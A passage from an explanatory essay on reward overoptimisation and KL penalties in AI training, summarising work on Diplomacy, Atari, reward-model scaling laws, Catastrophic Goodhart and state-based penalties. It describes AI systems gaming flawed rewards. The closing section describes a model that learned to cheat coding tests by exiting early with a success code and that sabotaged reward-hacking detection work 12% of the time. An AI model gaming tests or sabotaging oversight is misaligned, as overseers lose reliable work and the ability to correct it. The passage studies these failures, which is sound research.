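The researchers would also have to vary how many training levels place the coin away from the end, and test the agents throughout training. Under the constant rule from the kart example, if 2% of levels separate the two goals, a clone that starts out running to the end 95% of the time needs about 1,470 updates before it goes for the coin half the time. An agent that starts with no preference goes for the coin half the time from the beginning. After 10,000 updates, both would go for the coin nearly every time, so a test at the end of training would not show the effect of the demonstrations.

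The clones would probably play better than the untrained agent at first, so a fair comparison would match the agents by skill as well as training time. Otherwise, an agent that falls into lava before reaching either target would appear to have no goal.

Each of these experiments covers only part of this comparison. Langosco and colleagues trained no clones in CoinRun. Jelley and colleagues trained clones but never moved the jump pads, and Zhao and colleagues tracked styles of mathematical answer that all served the same goal. De Haan and colleagues come closest on imitation, because they compared clones with and without a misleading cue, but they used the reward to choose between finished policies.

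## When the reward is only a stand-in for the true objective

In CoinRun, the reward measured exactly what the designers wanted, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. Few rewards outside games are that accurate. A chatbot's reward model, for example, learns from a limited number of human judgments, so it gives high scores to some bad answers. Training hard on such a reward can cause *overoptimisation*, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the true objective gets worse. Designers hope that a KL penalty will prevent this by keeping the agent's behaviour close to its clone's, because people rarely do the things that exploit a flawed reward.

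### Three answers to a medical question

Suppose a chatbot usually answers a medical question vaguely but harmlessly, sometimes gives a useful answer, and very occasionally makes up a dangerous answer that sounds confident. The reward model was trained on ratings from people who liked confidence, so it scores the made-up answer highest.

| Answer | Probability under the clone | Measured reward | True value |
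|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Useful | 9.99% | 1 | 1 |
| Confident invention | 0.01% | 5 | −10 |

Korbak and colleagues' formula for the best penalised policy multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

| Policy | Useful | Invention | Average measured reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.100 | 0.099 |
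| $\beta=2$ | 15.5% | 0.11% | 0.160 | 0.143 |
| $\beta=1$ | 22.9% | 1.25% | 0.291 | 0.104 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 19.2% | 57.3% | 3.06 | −5.5 |

At $\beta=2$, training multiplies the useful answer's frequency relative to the vague answer by 1.6, and the invention's by 12. The invention started out so rare that it still hardly matters, and the true value rises. At $\beta=0.5$, the factors are about 7 and 22,000, so the invention becomes the most common answer.

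The true value peaks at about 0.152, near $\beta=1.4$. The agent is already worse than the clone just below $\beta=1$, but a designer who watched only the measured reward would see steady improvement. Testing the reward model on the clone's own answers wouldn't give much warning either, because the measured reward and the true value have a correlation of 0.88 across those answers.

If the clone produced the invention once in a million answers instead of once in 10,000, the designers could weaken the penalty further before the average true value fell to zero, at about $\beta=0.43$ instead of 0.87. But with a weak enough penalty, the invention would still come to dominate the answers.

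### Human conventions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. The players write their orders and reveal them at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so allies have to anticipate each other. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk to each other. A player as good as the other six earns an average score of one seventh, or 14.3%.

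In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. In a two-player version of the game, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, a single DORA scored only 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games. In the reverse match, a single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs.

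Suppose two allies must each choose one of ten targets, and the attack works only if they choose the same one. An agent trained with copies of itself can settle on target 7 and succeed every time with them, but it will fail with people if they usually choose target 3. Self-play rewards all ten conventions equally, so the agent has no incentive to learn the human one. Two separately trained versions of DORA also did badly against each other. One scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% when the roles were reversed.

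The game's scoring rules were exact, but the agent's score against copies of itself was only a proxy for its success among people. The gap between the two matters less in a balanced two-player contest, where there is a strategy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent.

Starting from human games helped at first, but more self-play reduced the benefit. The best human-started agent in the 2021 work scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 updates and 28.4% after 300,000. During training, this agent always took its candidate moves from the human clone. A version that updated the source of its candidate moves scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

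*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent whose training used human play throughout. Diplodocus plans each turn as if every player wanted a high score but received a KL penalty for departing from a model trained to imitate human play. The size of the penalty varies, so the planning covers players who follow human habits closely and players who mostly pursue the score. When Diplodocus picks its own move, it uses a very small penalty, so it plays strongly while still modelling the other players as human-like.

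Two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent.

| Agent | How training used human play | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty toward the clone | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty for some modelled players | 26% | 3 |
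| BRBot | Learned to beat clones of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, and the standard errors are three or four percentage points, so the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is fairly convincing but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is not. In a larger test among agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. An agent that started from human games but had no penalty for straying from human play scored only 15%, so the human start added little without that penalty.

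This is good evidence that staying near a clone can protect a true objective that the reward misses. But Diplomacy is a favourable case because success depends on human conventions, which the clone has learned. In the medical example, the penalty instead has to keep the agent away from a rare action that the reward overrates.

Self-play had hurt an earlier agent in a similar way. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to imitate the players in more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further through self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues (2022), the self-play made the agent stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

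### Learned rewards in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games, first by imitating an expert human player and then by using a reward model that had no access to the game score. The reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips less than two seconds long. A program made these comparisons using the real score in most runs, and human contractors made them in the others. The researchers could then use the game score to check how well the agents were actually playing.

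This combination beat imitation alone in most of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress. But training on the human comparisons sometimes led the agent away from the game's objective. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked the agent down for dying, which the game doesn't punish, and it became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

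Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed, which shows that the reward models had loopholes. The researchers describe the new agents as trained "from scratch" but don't specify whether these agents had the demonstrations, so it's unclear whether starting from human play would have kept them from exploiting the loopholes.

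The agents didn't keep exploiting the reward when comparisons continued during training. Once an agent began to use a loophole, clips of that behaviour were included in the comparisons, and the reward model learned to score it lower. New feedback corrects the reward model, whereas a KL penalty only limits how far the agent can exploit the reward model's errors.

### Rise and fall in early chatbots

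Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model could move from its starting policy before overoptimisation began. They started with GPT-3 models that had imitated human-written answers. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the "gold" standard instead. This gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score from a small reward model, and tracked its gold score.

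The gold score rose and then fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and the whole gain is gone at $d=e^{a/b}$. The second distance is $e$ times the first, so the divergence there is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large. If the gold score peaks at a divergence of 10, it returns to its starting level at about 74.

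With larger reward models, the gold score rose further before it fell. More comparisons also helped, though fewer than about 2,000 gave very little benefit. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and improved less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The penalty raised the measured reward at that distance, which widened the gap between the measured and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result might depend on their training settings. The gold scores came from another model, so the experiment measured a small model's errors relative to a larger one, not relative to people.

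Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons and finds that the same formula fits, with GPT-4's judgments as the standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect, so designers can't use the formula to work out how much extra data they need.

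### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

A small KL divergence also doesn't rule out a large problem. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse rewards that are usually accurate but occasionally have very large errors. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They distinguish *light-tailed* errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, from *heavy-tailed* ones, whose probability falls more slowly.

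Suppose the chance that one of the clone's outputs has a measured reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is heavy-tailed. If the agent produces outputs above $t=1{,}000$ once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in a billion, its average reward rises by more than 1, while its KL divergence from the clone is only about 0.013. If it instead produces outputs above $t=1{,}000{,}000$ once in a million attempts, the average rises by just as much, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. With a light tail such as $e^{-t}$, either change would require a KL divergence of about 1, so the agent couldn't get the extra reward while staying close to the clone.

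In the heavy-tailed case, the agent behaves like the clone in almost every attempt, so it may achieve no more of the true objective. Kwa and colleagues prove that these policies can earn any average reward while their KL divergence from the clone approaches zero. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the best penalised policy achieves more and more true value as the penalty weakens.

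Researchers tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The rewards looked light-tailed. In one calculation, using the best text from the search 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny share of possible texts. The proofs show that bad policies exist but don't show that training will find them.

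Light tails alone don't prevent overoptimisation. In the medical example, rewards never exceed 5, but the most harmful answer has the largest error. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar link between error and harm explains the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores. Designers can cap a reward to remove heavy tails, but this can create a new error. For instance, a trading agent whose reward counts profits and losses only up to a cap would have no reason to prefer a loss at the cap to one far beyond it.

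### When the clone is unsure what a person would do

The clone may also predict people's behavior poorly. Suppose a doctor would give the dangerous invention once in a million answers, but the clone was trained on too few similar questions to rule it out and gives it once in 10,000. With $\beta=0.5$, penalizing the agent for diverging from the doctor would leave the average true value at 0.31, while penalizing it for diverging from the clone gives −5.5.

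Cohen and colleagues argue that this problem could be severe for a capable agent. Cloning penalises the network for giving too little probability to what people do, but does much less to stop it giving some probability to things they never do. An ideal predictor facing a new situation should give some probability to many behaviours, especially those that are simple to describe. "From now on, do whatever earns the most reward" may be one of them. An agent could wait for something unprecedented to happen and then switch to that rule.

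Most of the agent's KL divergence comes from the moment it switches behavior. Afterwards, the predictor assigns high probability to the agent continuing in the same way, so continuing adds little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the total divergence is at most roughly the length of a program that describes the reward, the unprecedented event and a few other details. This limit doesn't depend on how long the agent acts afterwards. More human data helps extremely slowly, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

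They looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent's total KL divergence was limited to 10 or 20 for each conversation of 256 tokens. With a limit of 20, it learned to say almost nothing, and the student fell silent too. Much of the divergence came early, as the agent established the silence, and maintaining it added little more.

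A budget of 10 is enough for the agent to always do something that would otherwise happen in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly say nothing even that often. A separate language model judge preferred the original model's teaching to the agent's in 85% of comparisons at a budget of 10 and 89% at a budget of 20. The effect didn't weaken in longer conversations, so a small average penalty per word can be misleading.

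The theorem concerns an idealised predictor that no computer can run, and the silent teacher in the experiment is very different from an agent that escapes human control. The experiment supports the narrower claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour to which its clone still assigns some probability.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious clone, which considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action 2%, 1% and 0%, the clone gives it 0%. The resulting probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the clone asks a person for help. If the true model of the person is among those it considers, a penalty for departing from this clone is at least as strict as a penalty for departing from the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version,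 and it would sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer.

### Penalising changes in the states an agent reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose changing the penalty. A KL penalty usually compares the actions two policies choose in the same state, but over a long task, small changes in action can lead to very different states. In one of their simulations, an agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the agent gives slightly less insulin each time, its actions stay close to the original policy's, but the patient's blood sugar eventually moves far outside the healthy range.

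Their penalty compares how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action. Let $\mu$ be these frequencies for the agent and $\mu_0$ the frequencies for the starting policy. Let $r$ be the correlation between the measured and true rewards under the starting policy. If $P$ is the agent's gain in measured reward and $G$ its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations, then

$$G\ge\frac{1}{r}\Big(P-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right].$$

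With $r=0.8$, $P=1$ and $\chi^2=1$, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. With $\chi^2=4$ instead, the bound is negative, so the true reward might fall.

The $\chi^2$ divergence penalizes actions that used to be rare much more heavily than KL does. In the medical example, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the KL divergence about 40-fold, from 0.12 to 4.8, and $\chi^2$ about 1,900-fold, from 1.7 to nearly 3,300. This also helps with the heavy-tailed reward above. As $t$ rises from 1,000 to a million, the KL divergence shrinks, but $\chi^2$ grows from about 1,000 to about a million. Comparing states instead of actions wouldn't be enough by itself, because Kwa and colleagues' result also applies to a KL penalty on states.

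Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method with deliberately flawed rewards. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
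| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled a few cars and earned more reward when the average speed of all cars rose. Without a penalty, its cars blocked the ramps onto the motorway, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. People hardly ever stop on a ramp this way, so either penalty discouraged it. The new penalty made the largest difference for insulin, where the ordinary one didn't improve on the starting policy.

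These results show each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers chose by checking the true reward, something designers usually can't do. The new penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, so designers could more easily guess one that works. But it is harder to calculate, because a second network has to estimate how the states the agent reaches differ from those the starting policy reaches. It also couldn't supply what the reward left out, and in the pandemic task the agent still did far worse than one trained on the true reward.

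For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising states is equivalent to penalising actions, so only the switch from KL to $\chi^2$ matters. That switch raised the true score slightly, from 16.81 to 16.94. The starting policy scored 16.37, and the score without a penalty was 9.16. The choice between states and actions matters more for language models that work through many steps, use tools or hold long conversations.

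### Cheating on programming tasks

Language models now do much of their reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where tests decide the reward. A model can sometimes make the tests pass without writing a correct program, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study of it, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, such as ending the test program early with the exit code that signals success, either in its prompts or by training it on synthetic documents. They then trained the model on tasks they knew were open to cheating, taken from Anthropic's real training.

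The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also got worse in ways the reward had never favoured. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still behaved badly when working as an agent.

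The starting model seems to have mattered in two ways. First, it already knew the cheats, so reinforcement learning could find and reward them. Coverage makes bad actions easier to find as well as good ones. Second, what the model had learned about cheating from text seems to have affected how far the bad behaviour spread. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. The researchers suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the prompt breaks this association.

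Geodesic's 2026 toy model helps show how much a cheat's starting probability matters. In the model, an honest method solves 80% of tasks and a cheat always earns the reward. Under the constant rule from the kart example, a cheat that starts 10,000 times rarer than the honest method becomes equally common after about 460 updates. One that starts 100 million times rarer needs only about twice as many. But this calculation assumes that training measures average rewards exactly. In a real run of a million attempts, the model would probably never try the rarer cheat unless practice on related tricks made it more common first.

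Tice and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that a model's starting point can still influence its behavior after post-training. But they don't show how often models with different starting points would cheat after the same reinforcement learning on the same flawed tests.
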